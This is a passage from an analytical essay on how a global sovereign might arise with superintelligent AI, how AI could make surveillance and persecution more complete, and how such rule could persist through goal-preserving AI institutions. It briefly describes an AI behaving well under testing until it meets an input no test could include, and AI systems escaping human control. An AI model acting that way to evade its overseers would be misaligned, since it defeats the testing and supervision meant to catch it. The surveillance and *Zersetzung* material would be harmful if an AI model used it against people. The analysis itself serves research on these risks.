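Governments might also create a sovereign because they feared the alternatives, such as an arms race or an AI that escaped human control. For example, two powers that distrust each other might agree to limit the training of advanced AI and set up an inspectorate to check compliance. The inspectors would use AI to help them understand systems more intelligent than they are. If someone then cheated, the parties might give the inspectorate the means to shut down data centres without permission. The treaty would produce a sovereign only if the inspectorate became strong enough to overrule the governments that founded it, a power far beyond what nuclear inspectors have today.

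An alliance of countries could also come to control the whole world. Forethought considers whether countries that had together outgrown the rest of the world might fear that a majority of them would split off and outgrow the others. One suggested remedy is to use AI to make a binding promise never to break up. A dominant alliance that no member could leave, with machines enforcing its rules, would come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even though its members might only have wanted to protect themselves from one another.

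The main obstacle is that the powers whose consent matters most also hope to win the AI race. In January 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* quoted President Trump's declaration that America had started the race and was going to win it. A country that expects to lead has little reason to accept a common authority, and one that expects to fall behind may suspect that the leader wrote the rules. Bostrom's preference for founding a singleton on fair terms, before anyone is far ahead, is a sensible but incomplete safeguard. The founders could also give the singleton a narrow mandate and an expiry date, but these would protect people only while somebody outside it could enforce them.

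### Why there may never be one

All of these routes require somebody to get far ahead or everybody to agree, and it's possible that neither will happen. Forethought's strongest argument for expecting several powers is that an American company with a superintelligent system still needs workers, machines and raw materials, and most of the world's supply of these is abroad. The company profits by selling its services to, say, a German manufacturer, and having the AI tell the workers how to turn a car plant into a robot plant. The robots are then in Germany, and they build the next generation there too. If several American companies compete for the contract, the German firm may keep most of the gains.

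Whether this leaves power spread out depends on who owns the plant. Forethought raises the possibility that American companies could use their profits to buy most of the world's physical capital, or instruct their AIs not to help foreigners copy anything. Germany could still tax the plant's owners or take the plant over, since it would be on German territory, but this would help only as long as the AI leader couldn't respond with force.

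The US government already tries to slow the spread of AI technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 is the most advanced chip Nvidia can sell to China under licence, and that the Commerce Department tightened the rules further in November 2026, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. But he also wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using, which suggests that China can build capable AI despite the restrictions. A ban on selling certain chips also falls far short of the near-total blockade of knowledge and products that outgrowing the rest of the world would require.

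Deterrence is another reason to expect several powers. Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead. This omission matters because a government that could see itself becoming irrelevant within ten years would have strong reason to act in the second or third year, with an embargo, sabotage or a threat of war. Economic size wouldn't decide such a conflict. North Korea produces a tiny share of world output, yet far richer countries hesitate to attack it because it has nuclear weapons. A country with 90% of world output would not be a global sovereign while others could still destroy its cities. To become one, it would have to use its wealth to build a reliable defence against their weapons, or persuade them to disarm.

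Governments have similar reasons to restrain companies. A firm building enough industry to rival a state would also be acquiring the means to make weapons, and its government could break it up, regulate it or nationalise it. The firm might go to court, lobby, and try to make the government too dependent on its services to risk a dispute. Nationalisation would stop the company from ruling the world, but it would also put the best AI under the head of state's control, a danger that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

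Members of an alliance might also hold back for fear of being excluded next. If a hundred people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same. People who foresee this may prefer a rule against anyone doing it. Forethought considers this a weak restraint on a single country, whose government can stop its regions from breaking away, or on an alliance with a shared ideology such as democracy.

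The case that several powers will persist is strong for the near future but weaker further ahead. A would-be sovereign would have to overcome copying, deterrence and regulation, all of which operate today. But a sovereign needs to succeed only once, so these checks have to keep working after each new advance in AI. Even if several powers remain, several of them could be tyrannies, since a coup in one country doesn't require control of the others.

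### The commitments of November 2026

Human control of AI became a common theme in diplomacy in late 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

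Bessent's own account leaves the scope of this understanding unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations, which would exclude smaller ones such as a single drone strike. China's official report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports a joint decision to draw up a plan for the wider relationship, but presents as Xi's view that the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

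Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval looks much the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove that requirement. The two countries still disagree about AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), so the understanding does little to slow the AI race.

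Burnham presented a broader British proposal to a parliamentary committee on November 30. Burnham called on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, and wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

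None of this is binding yet. The compact has no agreed text and no signatories, and the AI Security Institute has yet to publish the standards it wants governments to discuss at the G20 meeting in Miami in December. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but they can decline both. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated British law. Burnham does intend to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, which is useful but has little to do with who controls a superintelligence.

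Even if governments fully enforced these promises, the promises would mostly guard against AI systems that escape human control. A president who personally commanded an army of obedient robots would satisfy the principle that humans must stay in charge, and a human would be behind every strike. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, but that isn't one of the four guardrails. The independent checks might uncover a secret loyalty inside an AI company if the experts looked for one and the company's government let them in.

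## How could control become more complete than in any past dictatorship?

No dictatorship has ever controlled everything its people did, partly because control takes so much work. Somebody has to watch people, interpret what they do, stop or punish the disobedient, and persuade everyone else that the regime is right. In the past only people could do these jobs, and there were never enough of them. AI systems could do much of the work, and a superintelligence could probably cover everyone on Earth at once.

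### What totalitarianism means

The word "totalitarian" began in 1920s Italy as a criticism of Mussolini's Fascists, who soon adopted it as a boast. In the 1950s, scholars applied it to dictatorships that went much further than older kinds. The classic definition that political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski published in 1956 has six features that support one another, as Brooker explains in *Non-Democratic Regimes*: an ideology, a single party that usually has one leader, a police force that uses terror, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons, and a centrally directed economy. In *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (1969), Friedrich and Brzezinski call the result "the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society". Four of the six features depend partly on modern technology, so better technology could plausibly make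 a more complete version possible.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt had set a stricter standard in 1951, counting only Hitler's Germany from 1938 and Stalin's Soviet Union from 1929 (with its later extensions in Eastern Europe) as totalitarian. Such regimes aimed to dominate each person in every sphere of life, and their ultimate goal was "the total domination of the total population of the earth". Arendt saw the concentration camps as their laboratories, where guards used terror and torture to destroy people's capacity to act spontaneously.

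A ruler with a superintelligence might control people more completely than either regime and still fail Friedrich and Brzezinski's test, which requires a mass party and a system of terror. Party members carry a dictator's orders into every factory and report back, but AI systems could do both. A ruler who can prevent disobedience also has less need of terror. Such a ruler would still meet the looser criterion used by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which is the complete and enforced subservience of the whole population to the state.

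By that criterion, real regimes fell well short. Friedrich and Brzezinski themselves described "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where people could keep their distance from the regime. Local Nazi leaders could make people attend meetings and look enthusiastic, but a historian whom Brooker quotes calls this "largely a mutually agreed charade". Some elderly German workers, facing defeat in the war, said they had worked hard under the Kaiser, the Weimar Republic and the Nazis, and expected to work hard for low wages under the communists too.

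### Watching people took people

Surveillance used to require a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff on 31 October 1989, according to Gieseke in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a revised estimate of 189,000 informers that year, in a country of about 16 million.

| | Number in 1989 | Inhabitants for each one | Number needed for 8 billion people |
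| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time staff | 91,015 | 176 | 46 million |
| Informers | 189,000 | 85 | 95 million |

At the Stasi's ratio to population, a worldwide secret police would need about 140 million people, nearly nine times the population of East Germany. Its leaders would also have to worry about the loyalty of each of them.

Even these numbers make the surveillance look closer than it was. Only about half of the staff did operational work, even on a broad definition, and more than a fifth were guards. The historian Gary Bruce points out in Spiekermann's *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014) that nearly two in five informers either lent the Stasi a room for secret meetings or reported only in general terms on society. The rural district of Perleberg had about 90,000 inhabitants, 18 operational officers and roughly 600 informers, who wrote a little over 5,000 reports in a typical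 year. At one report per person, it would have taken almost 18 years to cover everyone in the district.

The Stasi therefore had to choose what to pursue. From 1961, 70 to 80% of its arrest cases involved people who had tried to leave the country, according to Gieseke's chapter in Spiekermann. The state crushed strikes and collective petitions, but workers could grumble about wages, prices and shortages and had a clear sense of how far they could go. Many East Germans may hardly have felt the Stasi's presence.

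The Stasi also had to work out what the information it collected meant. In one of Bruce's cases, a 70-year-old man reported that his cleaner was a Western spy. Officers investigated for a year before concluding he was taking revenge on her for refusing a physical relationship. The Stasi also rewarded officers for meeting informers often, so they held many meetings (about seven a day in Perleberg) and sometimes blackmailed people into becoming informers, although their superiors knew informers recruited this way were unreliable.

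AI could remove most of this labour. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses the dangers of AI systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thinks they could probably break into any computer in the world, then read and make sense of all electronic communications. They could also make sense of in-person conversations if a government had enough devices to record them. The government could then get a list of everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so.

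This might not require a change in the law. Amodei thinks the US constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. In the past, the recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could have sorted through them.

### What it would cost to read everything

Using AI to read everything people say could become cheap. *Are women really not more talkative than men?* (2025) cites a 2007 finding that men and women each speak about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, 8 billion people would say 128 trillion words a day. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this comes to roughly 171 trillion tokens a day.

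The 2007 figure may be too high. In the University of Arizona's *Are we talking less?*, the psychologist Matthias Mehl gives a newer estimate of 12,700 words, based on about 2,200 people in 22 studies. People seem to be talking less, and UMKC's *New paper* (2026) puts the fall between 2005 and 2019 at about 28%. Prices also vary widely between AI models, so the table below assumes three round figures.

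| Assumed price per million tokens | Yearly cost at 16,000 words a day | Yearly cost at 12,700 words a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 | $62 billion | $49 billion |
| $10 | $620 billion | $490 billion |

At $1 per million tokens, an AI could read everything a person says for less than $8 a year. Doing this for everyone in the world would cost $62 billion a year, about a twentieth of the almost $1.2 trillion that 80,000 Hours says NATO countries spent on their armed forces in 2023. A single large country could afford that, let alone a ruler of the whole world.

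Reading each word once wouldn't be enough to catch a careful conspirator. A remark about fertiliser means little unless the system can link it to the same person's question about detonators in March. One person's speech over a year comes to about 7.8 million tokens. Rereading the past year's speech every day for everybody would raise the yearly bill, at $1 per million tokens, from $62 billion to about $23 trillion. A much more sensible system would keep short notes on most people and reread the full record only for suspects. If one person in a hundred were a suspect, the daily rereading would cost about $230 billion a year.

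The largest omission is the microphones. Many people already carry one in their phone, but a ruler would still need a way to listen to those who don't, and those who leave the phone at home. The calculation also leaves out transcription, written messages and video. A day's words would be easy to store as text, since they would take up less than a petabyte (a million gigabytes), but the original sound and video would need far more space. The calculation also assumes that enough computer chips exist to do all this at the usual price, and it includes nothing for mistakes or for acting on what the system finds.

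### Enforcing the rules

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, which limits how repressive autocracies can be. Amodei expects obedient machines to remove that limit. He imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. Following people with drones would cost much more than listening to them. Even if a drone cost only $1,000, one for each person would cost $8 trillion before repairs. A ruler might need far fewer, since drones could go wherever the listening system found trouble.

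Most enforcement could work by blocking ordinary actions. If the same AI systems ran payments, transport and door locks, a dissident trying to travel to a meeting might be unable to open the front door or buy a ticket. Past police forces mostly punished people after they disobeyed, in the hope of deterring others, but deterrence never works on everybody. A ruler who could prevent disobedience wouldn't have to rely on fear.

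AI would also make subtle persecution easier. The Stasi used covert methods, known as *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), to wreck opponents' lives. These took more work than an arrest, and Gieseke mentions them as one possible reason the Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. An AI system could do this to a million people at once, for example by forging messages that end friendships or by making job applications disappear, and most of the victims would never know that anyone had done it.

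### Shaping what people believe

The dictatorships of the twentieth century worked hard to shape what people believed, using radio, newspapers and thousands of speakers who addressed people face to face. Friedrich and Brzezinski expected habit and indoctrination to gradually replace terror as new generations grew up under the regime. But a speaker gives much the same speech to everyone in the hall, and can't tell who is only pretending to agree.

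An AI system could hold a different conversation with each person. Amodei fears an AI companion that gets to know people over years and uses what it learns to shape all their opinions. He suggests this could in effect brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology. His evidence is that some people already fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while using them. These cases show that AI can strongly affect some people, many of whom may already have been lonely or ill. They are weak evidence that it could change the politics of a whole population against its will.

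If a global sovereign controlled every source of information in the world, people would have no foreign media to turn to, an advantage no earlier propagandist had. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television, and the Stasi noted with approval when a recruit's parents didn't.

The last tool on Amodei's list is strategic advice, a "virtual Bismarck" that would tell a ruler how best to use the others. He ranks China's government as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies, though he admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. His company also has an interest in some of his remedies, such as supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies. The essay is best read as an informed forecast, since nobody has yet built a system with all the abilities he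 describes.

### Evidence from systems already in use

Much simpler AI already helps governments control people. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared records of local protests in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. Unrest led the police to buy more of the technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The economists tested this using the weather, which partly determines whether people protest and which governments don't control. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. In later work on exports, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest.

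These results come from cameras that predate modern chatbots, so they probably understate what is possible now. They also show only that people protested less, and those who stayed home may have been just as angry.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) suggests that the problem isn't confined to dictatorships. The researchers traced six AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use, looking for features that made authoritarian practices easier. They relied on public sources such as audits, procurement notices and journalists' investigations.

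| System | Place | Use | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Police often give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public | Operators have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often |
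| Lavender | Gaza | Suggesting military targets | Analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds on a check |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combining police, medical and location data | It explicitly targets Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Taking metro payments by face | It led to the detention of 141 people over protests |

Sania and colleagues found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, including the linking of separate databases and human checks that achieved very little. They had expected large differences. The Israeli military disputes the account of Lavender and says its analysts verify that each target meets legal criteria.

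The comparison can't show that the type of government makes no difference, because the researchers recorded only the features that help repression and left those that restrain it for future work. They also chose only systems that were already documented well enough in English. The outcomes they report differ. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias, while the Chinese and Russian systems are still expanding. But the American and British systems are expanding too, so a democracy doesn't automatically correct itself.

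Surveillance cameras in Xinjiang use advanced computer vision, but investigators found that the authorities use simple rules to decide whom to detain. The system could hardly have been good at telling dangerous people from harmless ones, and the authorities detained people on a massive scale anyway. A government that is willing to lock up innocent people can use AI long before it is accurate.

### Would it work on everybody?

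One problem with watching billions of people is false alarms. Suppose one person in 10,000 is plotting against the ruler, or 800,000 people worldwide. A system that catches 99% of them and wrongly accuses only 1% of everyone else would flag 792,000 plotters and about 80 million innocent people, so about 99 in every 100 suspects would be innocent.

The Stasi could never have investigated 80 million people, but AI systems could examine each case again. If the second check were as accurate as the first and completely independent of it, it would still flag about 784,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people. In practice, the same misleading evidence might cause errors in both checks. Sania and colleagues note that Lavender treated frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, although people in a war zone often have to change both. A superintelligence would be much better at noticing such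 mistakes, which greatly weakens the objection but can't remove it, because some people haven't yet decided what they will do.

A ruler might tolerate the remaining errors. Arendt thought that the secret police of a fully totalitarian state would choose victims at random. But random punishment gives people less reason to obey, since obedience doesn't keep them safe.

Encryption offers less protection than it seems to. Even if no superintelligence could break a good cipher, an AI system that had taken over someone's phone could read messages as they did, and a microphone in the room would catch anything said aloud. Amodei says that people would need AI as powerful as the government's to defend themselves with better cybersecurity or their own drones. Under a global sovereign, nobody else would have it. 80,000 Hours points out that new technology could also help a resistance movement share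 information, which is a good reason for hope while a would-be sovereign still has rivals.

People can also hide what they think. Bruce borrows the Czech dissident Václav Havel's idea of outward adaptation to describe how many informers dealt with the Stasi. If everybody knew that a machine was listening, they would praise the ruler even at home, and most of those 128 trillion words a day would reveal very little about what they believed. A superintelligence could look for other clues, such as hesitations, purchases and friendships. It could also test people, for example by inventing a dissident designed to win a particular person's trust.

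Once people heard about such tests, frightened people would report every dissident they met as promptly as loyal people would, so the ruler still couldn't tell the two groups apart. But real dissidents couldn't find one another either, because anyone who approached a possible ally would look like part of a test. So a superintelligence might stop people from organising without learning what they thought. Controlling their conduct looks much easier than achieving the total domination Arendt had in mind.

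The last objection is that no central authority can know enough to plan a whole society. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of what they know about their particular place and moment never reaches a planning office. Prices coordinate these people without anyone having to collect all their knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

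A superintelligence with sensors everywhere would weaken this argument, because it could gather far more local knowledge than any ministry and calculate much faster. It would still struggle to learn what people wanted if they were never free to choose or had good reason to lie. The economy might also become harder to plan as AI systems made it more complicated.

But a ruler can control people without planning the economy well. Fascist regimes kept a form of private ownership, and a global sovereign could leave most markets alone while it suppressed dissent. The Stasi put political control ahead of prosperity. It acted against engineers and managers who had private contacts in the West, and Gieseke concludes in Spiekermann that this weakened innovation. This hurt East Germany because it needed its engineers. A ruler whose machines did the research and ran the factories would lose much less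 by silencing people. Hayek's argument is a strong reason to expect life under such a ruler to be worse than it could be, but a much weaker reason to expect the control to fail.

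## Could such rule last indefinitely?

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Bryan Caplan, summarising a book chapter for Econlib (2005), asks whether this was inherent or accidental. If totalitarian rule always collapses within a few decades, a global version would be terrible but temporary. But if the earlier regimes fell because of bad luck or avoidable mistakes, a later ruler could learn from them and last much longer.

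### Why past regimes ended

Hitler's regime ended because it lost a war, but Caplan attributes the decline of Stalin's and Mao's regimes to succession. Both men died in power, and their successors were much less murderous. The Soviet Communist Party fell from power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping restored some normal life and began introducing markets.

In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, which discusses the book within Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan explains why a revolutionary regime's later leaders are milder than its founders. Revolutions are dangerous, so the people who win them tend to be violent true believers willing to take risks. Once the regime is secure, joining the party becomes a good career move and attracts cautious opportunists who find mass murder distasteful. After two generations, they far outnumber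 the believers. Caplan thinks Mikhail Gorbachev was mostly one of these opportunists. He began his reforms without realising how much they endangered his own position, and by the time he found out, only a return to mass killing could have saved it. One of Caplan's readers adds that a ruthless dictator gets rid of anybody nearly as ruthless, so the candidates left when the dictator dies are bound to be milder.

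Comparison with richer and freer countries gave these successors a reason to change course. Caplan also blames it for the loss of faith among Soviet party members. An engineer who goes abroad to learn how to build cars also sees how many of the factory's workers own one. A regime could try to keep its future leaders ignorant of life abroad, but Caplan thinks it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

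This explanation fits the Soviet Union and China better than North Korea, where one family has held power since the 1940s next to a much richer and freer country. Caplan thinks hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, since they didn't have to fight their way to the top, but he admits many of them are awful tyrants. With so few totalitarian regimes to study, it's hard to tell whether succession usually weakens them or just happened to do so in two important cases.

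### What a world state and longer lives would change

A world state would have no neighbours to invade or outshine it. With no rivals to keep up with, it could also raise its future leaders in ignorance of any other way to live, though they might still learn about freer societies from history unless the regime rewrote it. Caplan therefore regards any movement towards world government as the great political danger. In Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

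Caplan thinks the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. Better lie detectors might help solve it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime could use them to avoid hiring anyone who didn't truly believe in its ideology. A more drastic solution is a ruler who doesn't die. Stalin had a life-extension programme, and Caplan estimates an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia today if it had made him immortal.

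Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, disagrees with Caplan. His analysis, cited in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Many dictators lose power in other ways, such as coups, long before old age. But an average can hide a few very long reigns. If a cure for ageing did nothing for nine dictators in ten and gave the tenth another 40 years, the average gain would still be four years.

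Sandberg's figure also comes from rulers who depended on human soldiers and officials. A global sovereign with loyal machines would face far fewer coups, so ageing would cause a much larger share of the remaining risk, and curing it would matter more. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and dictators becoming better at holding on to power.

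Even if the old causes of collapse were removed, new ones might replace them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue more directly that a regime could last. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It would have to preserve a record of its goals, keep acting on them, and stop anyone or anything from disrupting it.

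### Preserving the goals

Writing preserves goals rather badly. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about embryo research. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goals in a mind instead. An AI system could spend a long time questioning the founders about difficult cases, and its owners could then save it and consult it whenever a new problem came up. If it became possible to copy a human brain into software, the founders could store copies of their own minds.

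A saved mind is a very large computer file, and files can become corrupted. The usual protection is to keep several copies and compare them. Suppose a sovereign keeps five copies of its constitution and checks them once a year. Each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, independently of the others. The sovereign goes by the majority and replaces any copy that disagrees, so it loses the original only if at least three copies fail in the same year. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* copies fail is

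C(*n*, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies from *n*. With five copies, adding up the results for three, four and five failures gives 0.00000985, or about 1 in 100,000.

| Copies | Chance that a majority fails in one check | Chance over 10,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
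| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.3% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 4 in a million |

Going from five copies to eleven roughly doubles the storage needed and makes the constitution about 20,000 times safer over ten thousand years. Real error-correcting codes are more efficient. The same approach works for computation if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common answer.

But the calculation only works if the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance at each check that something has corrupted every copy at once, such as a faulty update sent to all of them. The chance of losing the constitution within 10,000 checks is then at least 63%, no matter how many copies there are. If the chance of a shared failure were 1 in a million per check, the total risk would still be about 1%, more than 2,000 times the figure for eleven independent copies.

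Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, but not larger accidents. A meteor that hits a computer destroys everything on it, so they would spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space. This protects against meteors and earthquakes, but not against a flaw in the original design or an argument that misleads every copy. Identical AI systems are especially likely to share these weaknesses.

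### Acting on them without drift

Error correction keeps a computer's data intact and its program running correctly, but it can't stop a correctly running program from learning something that changes its goals. This change, called value drift, could affect any AI system that governs a changing world, because such a system must keep learning.

An AI system's goals might change as it learns. They might stay the same if the system kept them separate from everything else it knew, but human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, any of which can change with experience, and an AI system's values might be too. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can shift. A system ordered to protect "humans" might have to decide, ten thousand years later, whether the word covers people who exist only as software.

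To remedy this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the most power to the systems that have changed least. Systems that had learned a great deal would do the everyday work, supervised by systems that had learned less. For an important decision, the sovereign would start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. It could also give several fresh copies the same facts in different orders. If their answers differed, something other than the facts had probably influenced them.

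This should prevent a lot of drift, but after a million years of change a briefing would amount to a long education, and whoever wrote it could influence the ruling. Testing is also limited, because an AI system might behave well until it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could check the factors instantly by multiplying them, and it would know that no test could have included them. Supervisors could watch closely whenever a system met something unprecedented, or inspect its internal computations for such a plan if they understood those computations well enough.

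An institution that was very afraid of its goals drifting could go further and refuse to think about troublesome arguments. It could ban philosophy, or stop technological progress so that few new questions arose. This might keep its goals stable for millions of years, but the institution would be trapped on Earth, where plants and animals will die out in one to two billion years as the Sun brightens.

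Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could probably eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are less sure of this than of the rest of their argument, because they can't identify every way that drift might happen. Their caution seems right, since nobody has yet been able to observe whether a learning AI system's goals change over a century.

The argument also depends on someone having solved alignment. A dominant institution could get by with solving a fairly easy version of the problem, because human-level systems would be enough and it could ban any faster or cheaper rivals that were harder to control. It could therefore spend years studying each system before using it. An autonomous AI sovereign would face a similar problem if it ever replaced or improved itself, since it would want its successors to share its goals.

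### Preventing disruption

The remaining dangers are accidents and enemies. Toby Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for the next million years. Machines should do better, because germs don't affect them and they could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption blocked the sun.

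Strikes couldn't hurt a sovereign whose machines did the essential work, so human enemies would have to attack it. Finnveden and colleagues consider having one human-level AI watch each person at all times. They estimate that renting the computing power for one such AI cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost roughly $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. Two decades at the slowest of these rates would cut the cost to $19 trillion a year, and a world full of AI workers would probably be much richer. A sovereign might also need far less surveillance if it only had to stop people building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

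Finnveden and colleagues accept that even a dominant institution might meet an alien civilisation at least as powerful, and would eventually run out of usable energy. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

All of this is about what would be feasible, not what is likely. The argument about disruption assumes an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that no such institution has ever existed, and that how one could arise is the most important question about lock-in. They see no obvious way for one to arise if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist to stop anyone from becoming that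 powerful. This is a good reason to doubt that lock-in will happen, but not to doubt that a global sovereign could stay in power once established.

### Ten years at a time

A ruler could stay in power indefinitely by repeatedly extending a temporary hold on it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves fairly secure for only ten years. They spend those years finding ways to stay in power for another twenty, then spend the twenty securing the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

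Longer and longer periods don't guarantee that the leaders stay in power, however. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. After ten periods, 10,230 years have passed, but the chance that they are still in charge is only 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. To last indefinitely, they have to reduce the risk per period fast enough, even though the periods keep getting longer.

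MacAskill describes seven developments that could help such rule last. They would produce what he calls persistent path-dependence, in which something that could easily have gone differently affects how good the future is likely to be for much of civilisation's lifetime.

| Development | Why early choices might last |
| --- | --- |
| Institutions run by AGI | AI systems enforce a constitution and consult the original version of themselves |
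| Immortality | Rulers don't have to hand over power |
| Design of new beings | Rulers choose what the next generation will want |
| Self-modification | People make some of their own beliefs or preferences permanent |
| Extreme technological progress | Few inventions are left that could upset the existing order |
| Global concentration of power | No competitor forces the ruler to change |
| Lasting advantage for defenders | Nobody can conquer territory that somebody else holds |

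Persistent path-dependence is broader than permanent rule by one government. In MacAskill's example, either the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence is created. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the future could still be better or worse because of who won. An advantage for defenders could also prevent a global sovereign. If nobody could conquer another star system, the groups that settled space first might keep their shares forever.

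Designing new beings might change dictatorship the most. Past regimes tried to indoctrinate children who were born with minds of their own. A ruler who could choose the desires of AI systems, and perhaps of human children, could fill the world with willing supporters. MacAskill points out that such a ruler wouldn't need totalitarian control, because there is no reason to spy on people who are certain never to rebel.

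MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his own mind and giving every post in the Politburo, the army and the police to a copy. This would be less stable than it sounds. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a person could come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness. Every copy of Stalin would presumably want to be the one in charge, and would have his skill at removing rivals. It would be safer to fill the posts with a newly designed AI that cared about the regime and not about its own position.

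### Competition and decay

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep a ruler's values stable. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle last forever, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that software consistently decays even though it doesn't age.

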